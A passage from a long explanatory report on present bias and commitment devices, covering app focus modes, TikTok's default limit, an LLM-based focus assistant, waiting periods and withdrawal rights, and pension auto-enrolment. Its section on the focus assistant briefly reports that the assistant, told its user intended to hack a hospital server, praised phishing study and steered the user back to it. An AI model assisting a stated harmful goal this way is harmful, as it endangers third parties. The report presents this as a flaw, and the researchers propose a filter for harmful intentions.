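People gave the Switch version the highest ratings, even though they could leave Focus with a tap. They often began in Focus to find a particular video without seeing any recommendations, then moved to Explore after watching it. So the Switch version may have helped by keeping tempting recommendations off the first screen, without blocking them later.

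The ratings are weaker evidence for switching than they look. Everyone used the Switch version last, when they knew the app best, and its advantage over Focus was statistically clear only for satisfaction. Explore was also a weak comparison. The researchers added the word "viral" to every search to make it more distracting, and its recommendations weren't based on what the person liked. Real YouTube recommendations would have been both better and more tempting.

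The study also didn't measure whether people spent less time on YouTube itself. They had been using its phone app for about 87 minutes a day, so even 145 minutes a week in SwitchTube was a small part of their viewing. But the ratings show that people can be happier with their time in an app without spending less time in it.

An assistant could apply the same idea after eleven by still helping with the job application but no longer suggesting new topics at the end of each answer. That would remove some of the reasons to stay, though it wouldn't get a determined user to bed. The user could still finish the work on a night when the extra hour is worth 14.

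### When the platform sets the limit

All of these tools reach only the users who want them. A platform can reach everyone else by turning a limit on by default. The SMART Act, a 2019 US Senate bill, would have required social media companies to limit every user to 30 minutes a day by default. Allcott and colleagues also suggest default limits that users can adjust or turn off. They think teenagers may not want commitment tools much, because they may not yet have firm views about how much social media is good for them.

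In March 2023, TikTok announced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18. After an hour, they have to enter a passcode to keep watching. According to internal documents from a Kentucky lawsuit, which NPR reported on in October 2024, TikTok's tests found that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107.

If every teenager had stopped after an hour, the average would have fallen by at least 48 minutes, but it fell by only 1.5 minutes, about 3 percent of that. Phone Dashboard's limits reduced use by 22 of a possible 53 minutes, or about 40 percent. The adults who used Phone Dashboard had volunteered for a study and chosen their own limits, and most of them had to wait before they could snooze or couldn't snooze at all. The teenagers hadn't volunteered or chosen their limits, and they only had to type a code to continue. A default can therefore reach almost everyone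 and still change very little, though these figures don't show which difference between the two groups mattered most.

### An AI that compares the screen with the plan

A language model can often tell a lecture on YouTube from a music video, which ordinary blockers can't do. Choi and colleagues built a computer assistant that asks users what they intend to do and checks whether they are doing it. If someone types "study", the assistant asks up to two questions, such as which subject. A language model then compares the user's screen with the intention every two seconds and gives it a score from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no match).

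A score of 0.5 or more counts as off-task. If the score stays that high for four seconds, the assistant politely asks whether the user would like to return to their task. It asks again every 30 seconds until they do, then praises them. Users can dismiss the messages or mark them as wrong, and the assistant takes these corrections into account for the rest of the day.

In the trial, 22 students and job seekers used three programs for a week each, in random order: the assistant, a simple reminder that asked for an intention and repeated it every 25 minutes whatever the person was doing, and a program that only recorded activity. Participants were off-task 10.4 percent of the time with the assistant and 16.6 percent with the reminder. They also rated their activity as closer to their intention with the assistant (4.44 out of 5, compared with 4.23 with the reminder).

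The percentages in the first result come from the same scoring method the assistant uses to decide when to interrupt, so they are not a fully independent measure. If the model misclassifies a useful activity as a distraction, a user who avoids that activity to stop the messages will appear more focused. The model's estimates also correlated only weakly (about −0.2) with people's own ratings of their sessions. Those ratings provide some independent support, but the difference is small, and participants knew that one of the three programs was an AI assistant.

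Choi and colleagues also tested the model on 77 hours of recorded computer use, which they made by mixing sessions on different tasks. The test used simulated users who corrected every false alarm, which real users don't do. Under those conditions, the model caught 75.5 percent of the off-task moments, and 95.9 percent of its alarms were correct.

The alarms would be less reliable in daily life, because people are off-task less often than in the test. The published figures imply that about 44 percent of the test moments were off-task, and that the model wrongly flagged about 2.5 percent of the others. If a real user were off-task 10 percent of the time, then out of 1,000 moments the model would catch about 76 of the 100 off-task ones and wrongly flag about 23 of the other 900. Nearly a quarter of its alarms would be wrong, compared with about 4 percent in the test. In the trial, users gave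 feedback on only 161 messages and marked 31 percent of those as incorrect. This isn't a true error rate, but it is much closer to a quarter than to 4 percent.

Participants found the assistant more disruptive than either of the other programs, and some complained about how often it interrupted them. About half worried about privacy because the assistant sends screenshots to an outside company's model. One participant turned it off when dealing with payments. A chatbot wouldn't need screenshots to judge a typed request, but it also wouldn't know what the user was doing in other apps.

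The assistant doesn't judge whether an intention is good. When Choi and colleagues told it that they intended to hack into a hospital server, it praised them for looking at a tutorial on phishing emails and tried to steer them back to that goal when they watched a lesson on ethics. They suggest adding a separate filter for harmful intentions.

For a user who wants to stop at eleven, the timing of the stated intention matters more. One participant felt able to go to bed earlier because they wasted less time on the computer at night. But the assistant asks for an intention at the start of each session, and it accepts "resting while watching YouTube" as readily as studying. A user who opens it at midnight and types "relax for an hour" counts as on-task for the whole hour. To help with a bedtime, the assistant would have to compare the midnight request with what the user said at noon, for example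 that only the job application may go past eleven. It could then allow work on the application and question other requests. It would sometimes be wrong, and a tempted user could learn to describe any chat as work on the application.

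## Waiting periods before a purchase and rights to withdraw after it

A law can make people wait before they get something, or let them have it at once and give them a few days to change their minds. Sellers and lawmakers often use "cooling-off period" for both, but here it means only the wait beforehand, and the right to change one's mind afterwards is called a withdrawal right. A buyer who does nothing ends up without the purchase after a cooling-off period but keeps it under a withdrawal right.

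### Time to think, or pleasure put off

A wait could change a decision by moving the reward out of the present and by giving the person time to think. In the beta-delta model, only the first matters, so a midnight user still takes the extra hour after the twenty-minute wait, when the reward is immediate again.

*Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2016) separated the two effects in an experiment with 122 online workers, who were each paid $20 for about three hours. The workers counted the zeros in large tables, which took about a minute per table. Each worker divided the tables between two one-hour work periods, and postponing work usually increased the amount to be done. On the steepest terms, a worker who put off 40 tables from the first period had to do 60 in the second. Workers who finished early could not leave early.

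The workers were in four groups, which differed in when they learned the terms, when they chose, and how soon the work began.

| Group | Learned the terms | Chose | First work period began | Average tables in the first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At the start | At the start | Right after choosing | 30.4 |
| Waiting period | At the start | An hour later | Right after choosing | 35.4 |
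| Commit | At the start | At the start | An hour after choosing | 31.6 |
| Delay control | After an hour | After an hour | Right after choosing | 29.1 |

The first two groups chose with the work about to begin, so the beta-delta model predicts the same answers from both. But the group that had waited took on 5 more tables in the first period than the immediate group, and put all the work there in 73 percent of their choices, compared with 46 percent. The commit group chose an hour ahead, as the user does at noon. If present bias were the whole explanation, this group should have done at least as well as the one that waited. It gained only about a quarter as much, which could be due to chance.

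The delay control group also waited an hour, but without knowing what the choice would be, and it did no better than the immediate group. So the delay helped only when people knew what they were going to decide.

Each group had only about 30 people, and the gain from waiting could plausibly be anywhere from 1 table to 9. A second experiment makes chance a less likely explanation. It tested 72 people in a laboratory, where they had no phones and couldn't talk to each other, and a wait again led to 14 percent more tables in the first period. Right after choosing, these people also answered trick questions that tempt a hasty reader into a wrong answer. Those who had waited scored no better, so the wait hadn't made them more careful in general.

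Imas and colleagues explain the result with a model by Gabaix and Laibson, in which people can't see future costs clearly and have to imagine them. A first attempt at imagining is unreliable, so people give it only partial weight. If that weight is one half, a loss of 10 tomorrow counts as 5 on average. A β of 0.5 would have the same effect, but here the cause is poor foresight. In the paper's simplified version, a second attempt closes half of the remaining gap, so the loss counts as 7.5. In general, if one attempt gives the future a weight of D, two attempts give it D(2 − D).

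At midnight, the hour is worth 6 − 5 = +1 to a user who has thought about tomorrow once, and 6 − 7.5 = −1.5 to one who has thought about it twice. On the night of the job application it is worth 14 − 7.5 = +6.5, so the user still goes ahead after the wait. (Strict Bayesian updating would give the loss a weight of two-thirds after the second attempt, which leads to the same decisions.) If this is right, a delay can also help at the moment it ends, provided the user spends some of it thinking about the morning. Someone who watches videos until the wait ends has probably thought about the morning only once.

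### Waiting with groceries

The third experiment in *Waiting to Choose* took place at a small grocery store in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Each of 258 customers received a coupon worth one bag of flour, plus another bag for each day they kept it, up to five. When customers could redeem the coupon immediately, 25 percent took the single bag on the first day. When they had to wait a day before the same schedule began, 9 percent did. Part of that difference may come from the walk to the store, since the second group had to come back to get any flour, while the first group was already there.

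*Behavioral Food Subsidies* (Brownback, Imas and Kuhn, 2020) reports a larger field experiment on grocery choices, in which low-income American shoppers could get 30 percent off fruit and vegetables, up to $10 a trip. Some shoppers got the details on their phones in the store, and others got them 4 to 48 hours earlier. People buy most groceries to eat later, so the wait didn't change how far away the pleasure of eating was.

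The discount alone raised spending on fruit and vegetables by about $5.11 a trip, and the wait added $1.46. But most of the shoppers with a wait could also choose between this discount and one on baked goods. When shoppers had no choice of discount, the wait added $1.14, which could be due to chance.

Planning is another possible explanation besides deliberation. A shopper who hears about a discount the day before can plan a meal and add spinach to the list, which is useful but different from having second thoughts about a cake. The wait also discouraged some shoppers. In the part of the experiment without a choice of discount, those with a wait completed an average of 2.6 of their four trips, compared with 3.0 for the others.

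Neither project shows how long a wait should be, or whether people still use the wait to think the twentieth time they encounter it.

### Handguns

In January 2024, six US states and the District of Columbia made buyers wait before receiving any firearm, and four more states did so for some types, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. The waits ranged from 3 to 14 days. They are meant to let anger or a suicidal crisis pass before the buyer has the gun, so they can't help when the buyer already owns one.

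*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) provides the best-known estimate. It covered every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014 and compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait with the change in other states over the same years. After adjusting for factors such as income, poverty, alcohol consumption and background checks, it found that waits reduced gun homicides by about 17 percent and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent. Homicides by other means didn't clearly change, so killers don't seem to have switched weapons.

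A state might choose to adopt a waiting period just as violence is changing for another reason, so Luca and colleagues also studied the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states from 1994 to 1998. Gun homicides again fell by about 17 percent, and gun suicides fell by 6 percent.

These findings aren't conclusive. The Brady Act required background checks as well as a wait, and although the researchers adjusted for the checks, it's hard to separate the effects of two policies that were often introduced together. Policing and the drug trade also changed at different times in different states, and the researchers couldn't adjust for those changes. They counted states that require a permit to buy a handgun as having a wait, though they report that the effect isn't limited to those states. Their suicide result doesn't hold up when they allow each state its own long-term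 trend.

Later work casts more doubt on the homicide figure. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates the effects of six kinds of gun law from the fifth year after they begin. For waiting periods, the central estimate is a 1 percent fall in gun homicides, with a plausible range from a 13 percent fall to a 14 percent rise, which excludes a fall of 17 percent. The central estimate for suicides is a 2 percent fall, and the range again includes zero. A 2018 study by Edwards and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that waits reduce homicides (Medical Xpress, 2018). RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) was more favorable, rating the evidence "moderate" for both firearm suicides and total homicides.

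More of the studies agree on suicides. Edwards and colleagues estimated that delays reduced gun suicides by 2 to 7 percent, according to the literature review in Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* The paper's own estimate, from county records for 1959 to 2019, is a 12 percent fall, or 0.92 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, with no sign of a shift to other methods.

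Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile with that one. Hadah and colleagues report a fall of 25 per 100,000 among people aged 55 and over. Even if this group made up only a fifth of the population, that would reduce the overall rate by 5 per 100,000, unless suicides rose steeply among younger people. And when states repealed their waiting periods, suicides without guns rose by 12.6 percent, while gun suicides rose by only 4.5 percent. Repealing a gun law shouldn't have that effect, so something else was probably changing in those states.

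Geographic differences are better evidence that the waits themselves matter. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* describes research by Arnold and Priestley, who found the largest reductions in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a wait, as we would expect if some people near the border drive across it to buy a gun. Waits probably prevent some suicides, but nobody knows the number with much precision. Estimates of the effect on homicides disagree, and the 17 percent figure is one of several.

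### A day's wait before the first crypto purchase

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applied the same idea to investments in October 2023, though some firms had until January 2024 to build the necessary systems. When a new customer asks to invest, a crypto firm must wait at least 24 hours before making an offer the customer can accept. The customer must then confirm that they want to go ahead. The firm must also warn them about the risk and check that they understand the product.

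The wait applies only to a customer's first purchase with each firm, so someone who has been buying for a month can put their savings into a new coin immediately. The rule helps most when the first purchase is the big one, or when someone loses interest by the next day and never opens the account.

The *Waiting to Choose* experiments suggest that the effect of the 24-hour wait depends on what the newcomer knows when it begins. Someone who has already picked a coin and an amount can spend the day imagining what losing that amount would be like, while a person who has only pressed "Sign up" is closer to the delay control group.

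There is no good public figure for how many people drop out during the wait, and one would be hard to interpret. Some of them reconsider, others go to a foreign exchange that ignores the rule, and some would have lost interest even if they could have invested at once. Because the wait applies to every newcomer, there is no comparable group without one. The FCA could learn more by letting firms randomly assign newcomers to waits of a few hours or a day, then comparing how much each group had invested and lost a year later.

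### Fourteen days to send it back

In the European Union, a consumer who buys online, by phone or from a door-to-door seller can usually withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the 14 days start at delivery. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but the buyer normally pays to send the goods back unless the seller has agreed to pay. If the seller doesn't tell the buyer about this right, it lasts up to 12 months longer.

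The American rule, the Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule, is narrower and doesn't cover ordinary online purchases. It dates from the 1970s and lets buyers cancel a sale of $25 or more made at their home until midnight of the third business day after the sale. For sales at temporary places such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds, the minimum is $130. The seller has to tell buyers about the right aloud and give them two copies of a cancellation form.

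A withdrawal right doesn't reduce the temptation to buy the $199 sneakers on Thursday night, and can increase it. Without the right, the order was worth 6 − 5 = +1 to the user, who counts the later loss of 10 at half. If they tell themselves they can always send the shoes back, they count only the bother of returning a parcel, say 3, in place of that loss. Also halved, this makes the order worth 6 − 1.5 = +4.5.

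They may not actually send the shoes back. Returning them is a chore, like cancelling an AI agent's order, and a naive user keeps putting it off, in this case until the last possible day, when they go to the post office.

But they have to remember to return the shoes. If there is a 5 percent chance each day that a user loses track of the return, by throwing out the box or forgetting the date, then only about half of such users would still be keeping track after 13 postponements, compared with about 90 percent after two postponements under a three-day limit. A long withdrawal period gives people more time to discover a fault, but for someone who already knows they don't want the shoes, it mostly increases the chance of forgetting to return them.

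Owning the item also makes a return less likely. People tend to ask more for something they own than they would have paid for it, which economists call the endowment effect. By the second week, the user is deciding whether to give up their own gold sneakers rather than whether to buy a pair for $199.

Since June 19, 2026, EU law has required companies that sell through a website or app to provide a withdrawal button wherever the right to withdraw applies. The button must be easy to find throughout the withdrawal period and carry a label such as "withdraw from contract here". The buyer confirms with a second click, and the company sends an acknowledgement. The button makes the most difference for subscriptions and other services, where two clicks may be enough. Buyers of physical goods such as shoes still have to pack and return them. The button also doesn't help buyers who forget that they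 meant to withdraw.

An assistant could help users who forget to return purchases in time. If it placed the order, it has the delivery date and the return deadline. Two days after delivery, it could have a return label ready and ask whether the user wants to keep the item.

### Why so few buyers cancel

The American rule has been in force for decades, but buyers seem to make little use of it. For his 2014 article *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods*, law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed sellers who have to give the cancellation notice, and they reported that customers almost never cancel. These are the sellers' own accounts, but it's hard to see why they would all hide a large number of cancellations.

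The simplest explanation for the low use of the right to cancel is that customers were happy. The rule may have made them happier, because salesmen have less reason to bully customers who they know can cancel. In that case low use would be a good sign. But this is unlikely to be true of every seller, since lawmakers created the right because of complaints about high-pressure selling at the door.

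A second explanation is that people don't know about the right to withdraw, or learn about it at a bad time. Buyers hear about it while signing, when they have just decided they want the product, and may not remember it a few days later. A seller or regulator could test this cheaply by texting half the customers a reminder on the second day. If those customers cancelled much more often than the rest, forgetting was a large part of the problem.

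Three days may also be too short. A homeowner who orders new windows on Monday can't judge their quality by Thursday, because they haven't been made yet. The right therefore offers very little protection against a disappointing product, though it does help buyers who regret their decision.

Online shoppers return many of the clothes they order, even though keeping them would take less effort, which suggests that inertia alone doesn't prevent withdrawals. They can see at once that a jacket doesn't fit, they expected to send some things back, and they never have to face the seller. None of this applies to someone buying from a door-to-door seller. Buyers evidently use a withdrawal right when the reason is obvious and returns are routine. Late-night regret over sneakers that fit is a weaker reason, so it is likely to lead to fewer returns.

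### What a wait costs, and who pays

A withdrawal right barely affects satisfied buyers, apart from whatever sellers add to their prices to cover returns, while a waiting period inconveniences everyone. Suppose a wait saves a buyer 4 units of harm when they would have regretted the purchase and causes 0.5 units of annoyance when they wouldn't. It then does more good than harm overall only if buyers would regret more than one purchase in nine. That seems likely for first crypto purchases at midnight, but not for groceries.

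A day's wait also matters a lot to some people, which the average doesn't show. A handgun waiting period applies equally to someone in a passing rage and someone who wants protection from a threatening former partner. The American door-to-door rule makes an exception for urgent cases by letting buyers give up their right to cancel in a genuine emergency. Someone who has called a plumber about a burst pipe can sign a handwritten statement, so the plumber can start work without worrying that the customer will cancel later. Writing a statement in one's own words takes more thought than ticking a box, but a seller with a practised story could probably talk some people into it.

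Sellers can also use a waiting period to persuade the customer to buy. In the experiments on waiting, nobody tried to change the participants' minds while they thought, but a real crypto firm has the customer's phone number and a day to send them good news about the coin. The FCA has limited this by banning bonuses for new crypto customers and for referring a friend, so the firm can't offer £50 to anyone who comes back. Withdrawal periods have a similar weakness, since a company that receives a cancellation can call to offer a discount. If an assistant imposes a wait, the company that runs it shouldn't use the time to promote what the user is waiting for.

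### Acts that nobody can undo

A right to withdraw is useful only to the extent that the effects of a purchase can be undone. Returning a gun for a refund cannot reverse a death. When the harm is permanent and can happen soon after the purchase, only a waiting period beforehand can help.

To protect sellers, EU law excludes some purchases from the right to withdraw, including custom-made goods, sealed software once the buyer has opened it, and anything whose price moves with financial markets. Buyers of a digital film lose the right as soon as the download starts, if they have agreed to that. They typically agree by ticking a box at purchase, when they are keenest to watch. The right is therefore missing in many of the cases where a mistake is hardest to reverse, and the law doesn't require a waiting period in its place.

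Irreversibility alone doesn't justify a waiting period, because some acts lose their value while people think. The last two seats on a cheap flight, for example, may be gone by morning. For flights at least a week away, US rules require airlines either to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or to let the customer cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. Both options secure the seats while the customer decides, but if the customer does nothing, the hold expires without a purchase, whereas a booking made under the cancellation option stands.

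Email programs that let people "undo" a message use the second arrangement. The program holds the message for a few seconds after the sender presses send, then sends it unless the sender objects. That is enough time to catch a wrong address, but it's much less likely to stop an angry message to an employer, because the sender is still angry ten seconds later. An assistant asked to send that message at midnight could hold it until morning and send it only if the user confirms it then. If the message has to arrive that night, the assistant could only ask for confirmation once before sending it.

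## Defaults and opt-outs in retirement saving

The best-studied default is automatic enrolment in workplace pensions. The employer pays part of each new employee's wages into a retirement account unless the employee opts out. This reaches naive employees as well as those who would sign up for a commitment. Most people stay in, but much of the effect on their savings disappears within a few years.

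The evidence comes mainly from American 401(k) plans, which let employees save part of their pay before tax. Employers often match part of what employees save, for example by adding 50 cents for every dollar. Employees can't easily withdraw the money while they work for the company. If they withdraw it after leaving, they usually owe income tax, plus a 10 percent penalty if they are under 59½.

### One company's switch to automatic enrolment

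Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American health care and insurance company that changed the default for its retirement plan on April 1, 1998. Until then, employees who wanted to join had to fill in a form or phone, choose a contribution of 1 to 15 percent of pay, and divide it among nine funds. From then on, the company enrolled new employees at 3 percent, with all the money in a low-risk money market fund. They could opt out or change the settings at any time.

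Among people hired in the year before the change, 37 percent were in the plan after 3 to 15 months at the company, compared with 86 percent of those hired in the year after. The increase was largest in the groups that had been least likely to join. Participation rose from 22 to 81 percent among Black employees and from 43 to 88 percent among white employees.

Other employers have had similar results. A review by Laibson, Madrian and Choi found that automatic enrolment raises participation by 26 to 91 percentage points. Employers introduced most of these schemes for everyone hired after a certain date, but in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) assigned the default at random to employees in Afghanistan. The default raised participation in a savings account by 40 percentage points, as much as a 50 percent match did.

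The default also pulled some people's savings down. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, 76 percent of the participants hired after the change contributed exactly 3 percent of pay. About 12 percent of all new employees would probably have joined anyway and contributed at a different rate. The average contribution among participants fell from 7.4 to 4.4 percent of pay. Participation more than doubled, but if we count everyone outside the plan as saving nothing, average saving rose by only about 40 percent, from about 2.7 to 3.8 percent of pay.

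### Why people stay at the default

Procrastination can keep people at a default that suits them badly. Suppose that changing the contribution rate takes a one-time effort of 10 units. Each month at the wrong rate, the employee loses the square of the gap between the current rate and the right one, so the loss is 1 unit at 1 point off, 9 units at 3 points off, and 16 units at 4 points off. The employee is naive and has a β of 0.5.

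Someone whose default contribution rate is 3 points off loses 9 units a month until they spend 10 units of effort to change it. They count future losses and effort at half, so they value waiting a month at a loss of 0.5 × (9 + 10) = 9.5. That is less than 10, so they wait. Next month they make the same comparison and wait again, and after a year they have lost 108 units to avoid a task that takes 10. Someone who is 4 points off loses 16 units a month, so they compare 10 with 0.5 × (16 + 10) = 13 and change the rate today. The second person ends up far better off because their default was bad enough to make them act.

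Madrian and Shea's data partly fit this account. After a month, 92 percent of automatically enrolled participants still had both the default contribution rate and the default fund, but after 15 months only 57 percent did. Nearly everyone who left the plan, however, did so in the first month. If many people had wanted to leave but were putting it off, more should have left later. So most participants probably didn't mind saving, though many were slow to decide how much to save and where to invest it.

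Employees may also take the default as advice. The clearest evidence comes from people hired before automatic enrolment began, who still had to sign up and choose a fund themselves. Those who joined the plan after April 1998 were much more likely than earlier joiners to choose the money market fund, which had become the default for their new colleagues. They didn't copy the 3 percent contribution rate in the same way, so they seem to have trusted the company's judgement about funds more than its judgement about how much they could afford to save.

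A third explanation is inattention. If people forget about the plan, a reminder should help, but it didn't seem to in an experiment that Carroll, Choi and colleagues report in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*. Researchers mailed a survey about retirement saving to 1,503 employees who hadn't joined their company's plan. Of the 123 who answered, 3.3 percent joined in the next four months, compared with 3.7 percent of those who didn't answer. The first figure represents only about four people, but it gives no sign that thinking about the plan is enough to make people join.

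Employees who keep the default because they are procrastinating need one that is close to what they want, or so unsuitable that they act. Those who keep it because they take it as advice need the advice to be good. *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* (Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, 2015) found that both the best default and the size of the benefit depend on why employees keep the default.

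### Agreeing today to save more next year

Automatic enrolment at 3 percent leaves many people saving too little. The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi designed Save More Tomorrow to raise the rate without asking anyone to give up money now. Employees agree to increase their contributions later, usually when they get a pay rise, so their take-home pay doesn't have to fall. The increases happen automatically unless the employee cancels.

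Suppose that saving $100 of a month's pay is worth $150 to an employee in retirement. With a β of 0.5, saving from this month's pay is worth 75 − 100 = −25, so they refuse. Saving from next year's pay is worth 0.5 × (150 − 100) = +25, so they agree. When the date comes, they still have no reason to cancel, because a change to a contribution rate usually affects only later pay. At Madrian and Shea's company, for example, new employees' changes took effect in the second pay period. Cancelling would free up only money they don't have yet, which they still think is worth saving. The payroll delay gives them some of the protection that a gambler gets from having to wait for a higher deposit limit.

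Thaler and Benartzi's 2004 study found that employees who signed up for such increases raised their contributions year after year. But these employees had chosen the programme, like the savers who opened locked accounts. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) recounts that some employers later made the increases the default, and that the share of employees with them rose from about 25 to 85 percent. Benartzi and Thaler estimated that automatic increases added $7.4 billion to American retirement savings in 2013, assuming that people who accepted them saved an extra 3 percent of their income.

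### How the gains shrink

That assumption now looks too generous, because people without a helpful default often start saving later on their own. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) used data from over 100 American plans and a representative British panel. Automatic enrolment had the usual large effect after 12 months, but the average gain in savings was modest after 36 months, since many people who had to sign up for themselves had joined and were catching up. Automatic enrolment still made savings noticeably more equal. In a 2019 draft, Choukhmane's model predicted almost no lasting effect on wealth except among people with the lowest lifetime earnings.

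People can make up for missed contributions by saving more later, so staying out of a plan for two years costs them less than it would if they never caught up. Their inertia therefore doesn't imply an enormous reluctance to do the paperwork. Choukhmane estimates that the effort of switching is equivalent to about $250, compared with thousands of dollars in earlier studies.

Choi and colleagues also took job changes into account. They studied nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both between 2005 and 2011, and compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they calculated the steady contribution rate that would have produced the same final savings, after subtracting early withdrawals and any match the person lost by leaving.

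The table shows the average effect in percentage points of income. The first two columns are calculated from the declines that Choi and colleagues report. The first column is a projection from people's first year, based on the assumption that 85 percent accept the automatic increases.

| What the companies introduced | Projected from the first year | After later choices and lost matches | After withdrawals too |
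|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enrolment | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Automatic increases for people already enrolled by default | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Both at once | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

Across all nine companies, the effect falls from 2.6 to 0.6 points.

Much of the drop for automatic increases comes from people who didn't take them. In a larger group of 21 plans, 43 percent of employees got the increase on the first date, 36 percent on the second and 29 percent on the third. The earlier figure of 85 percent came mostly from plans where researchers could see only who had opted out before the first increase was due. However, some people got no increase because they were already saving at or above the plan's ceiling for automatic increases. At one of the nine companies, only 17 percent of employees got the first increase, but 43 percent of those below the ceiling did. Most people who did get the increases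 would probably have raised their contributions at a similar pace anyway.

The effect of automatic enrolment on savings shrinks further when people leave their jobs. On average, they cashed out 42 percent of their balance when they left. Employers could close accounts holding less than $1,000 without the employee's consent and send a cheque, and almost all of that money left the retirement system. Automatic enrolment creates many small accounts, so the people it brings into the plan are especially likely to lose their retirement savings this way. They can withdraw the money just when they may be out of work, and those whose present bias had kept them from joining a plan may withdraw it for the same reason.

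Nine companies are a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people behave the same way in every later job. More employees accept the increases in plans run by the investment company Vanguard (63 percent on the first date). When Choi and colleagues applied Vanguard's acceptance rates, the effect rose to 0.9 points for automatic increases alone and 1.1 for both policies together. Even the lower estimates aren't trivial, since 0.6 points was about a fifth of what employees saved without automatic enrolment at the companies that introduced only that policy. American law now requires most newly established 401(k) plans to have both policies.

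### Savings on one side, debt on the other

People who save more at work have less to spend, and some of them borrow. An earlier study by Beshears and colleagues, which Choi and colleagues cite, found no significant effect of automatic enrolment on debt other than car loans and mortgages. A 2024 study led by Beshears, with a much larger sample, found that extra unsecured debt, such as credit card balances, offset about 20 percent of the new pension savings. People enrolled automatically were also more likely to have a mortgage, but less likely to get into financial distress.

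Borrowing usually costs more than savings earn, so extra debt equal to 20 percent of the extra saving can cancel most of the return. If someone has an extra $100 in a pension earning 5 percent and an extra $20 on a credit card charging 20 percent, they gain $5 a year and pay $4 in interest. An employer's match would still leave them well ahead, and the fall in financial distress suggests that most people cope. But the average may conceal some people who pay a lot of interest on money they borrowed because of automatic pension contributions.

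### Requiring a choice

An employer can also set no default and make everyone decide, which is called active choice. Carroll and colleagues found a large financial services company that had done this without intending an experiment. Until November 1997, it required new employees to return a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. The form came in a packet with others that the law required, and only about 5 percent of employees failed to return it. The company then switched to telephone enrolment, so employees who wanted to join had to call.

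After three months, 69 percent of employees hired under the old system had joined, compared with 41 percent of those hired a year later. The later group took 30 months to reach the same level. The form doesn't seem to have rushed people into choices they wouldn't otherwise have made, since their contribution rates were close, on average, to the later group's after 30 months.

Other things changed along with the form. People believed that if they declined at first, they would have to wait until the following January to join, which may have pushed some to join at once. That effect should have disappeared within a year, but the gap was still 17 points after two years. The study also can't separate the effect of requiring a choice from that of using paper instead of a telephone.

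Active choice works best when people want different things and tend to put off decisions. The employees in the earlier example lose 10 units when they change their rate, and they lose more each month they stay at the wrong one. At one company, equal numbers of employees want to save 5, 6 and 7 percent, and at another, equal numbers want to save each whole percentage from 2 to 10. The table gives the average loss per person over a year.

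| Rule | Staff who want 5 to 7 percent | Staff who want 2 to 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Default of 6 percent | 8 | 40 |
| Default of 0 percent | 10 | 25 |
| Required choice | 10 | 10 |

At the first company, the 6 percent default is right for a third of the staff and nearly right for the rest, so it isn't worth making everyone fill in a form. At the second, the same default leaves many people 2 or 3 points off, and they never get round to changing their rate. A default of 0 does better there than 6 percent because it is so far off for most employees that they change it, but none of the possible defaults does better than making everyone choose. If no employees at either company were present-biased, they would change a wrong rate at once, and the 6 percent default would be best at both companies, with average losses of about 7 at the first and 9 at the second.

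Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. In their model, people know about their present bias, and the effort of changing varies from day to day. A deadline therefore has a drawback, because it stops people from waiting for a convenient day. Requiring a choice is still best when people procrastinate strongly enough, even if their needs differ only a little. When procrastination is milder, a default in the middle suits people with similar needs. If their needs differ widely, either a required choice or a default towards one end can be best.

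The model assumes that employees know better than their employer what is good for them. That is plausible for how much to save, which depends on their children, debts and other savings, but much less plausible for choosing among nine funds. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest that an employer can require employees to choose a contribution rate, while it can put the money in a sensible default fund unless they pick another.

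### When a default is fair

A default is easier to defend when people can leave it with little effort and without losing other benefits. Britain raised the minimum default pension contribution from 2 to 5 and then 8 percent of income, and opt-outs didn't rise significantly. Many employees may have stayed because opting out also meant losing their employer's contribution, which had risen to 3 percent of income, rather than because they were content with the higher rate. In the United States, many employees refused automatic increases, which they could do without leaving the plan.

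A default should also suit most of the people it covers. The default at the company Madrian and Shea studied was poor by that standard, since only about 1 percent of employees hired earlier had chosen to contribute 3 percent of their pay and invest it all in the money market fund. It still helped people who could afford to save but would otherwise have saved nothing. It was worse than no default for someone who would have chosen 6 percent but stayed at 3, and perhaps for a single parent who was already borrowing to pay the rent.

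It also matters who gains when people stay at the default. That company matched half of the first 6 percent of pay after a year's service. An employee who stayed at the default of 3 percent got a match of 1.5 percent of pay, while one who moved to 6 percent got 3 percent. The employer saved money on employees who stayed at 3 percent but would have chosen 6 percent without the default, though it also paid a match to many who wouldn't have joined otherwise.

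Employers can also gain from rules that limit how much of the match departing employees keep. At four of the nine companies in Choi and colleagues' study, employees had no right to any of the match until they had worked there for three years. In Vanguard's plans, 30 percent of departing employees leave before they have earned the full match, and those who forfeit some of it lose 40 percent of their balance on average. To avoid the suspicion of profiting from inertia, an employer could let employees keep the match from the first day and set the default contribution rate at the level that earns the full match.

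An assistant's provider could profit from the same inertia if it took a commission on each sale and set its shopping agent to buy without asking unless the user changed the setting. A default bedtime, by contrast, would reduce usage of the assistant.

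## Choosing a mechanism for an assistant: strictness, exceptions and release

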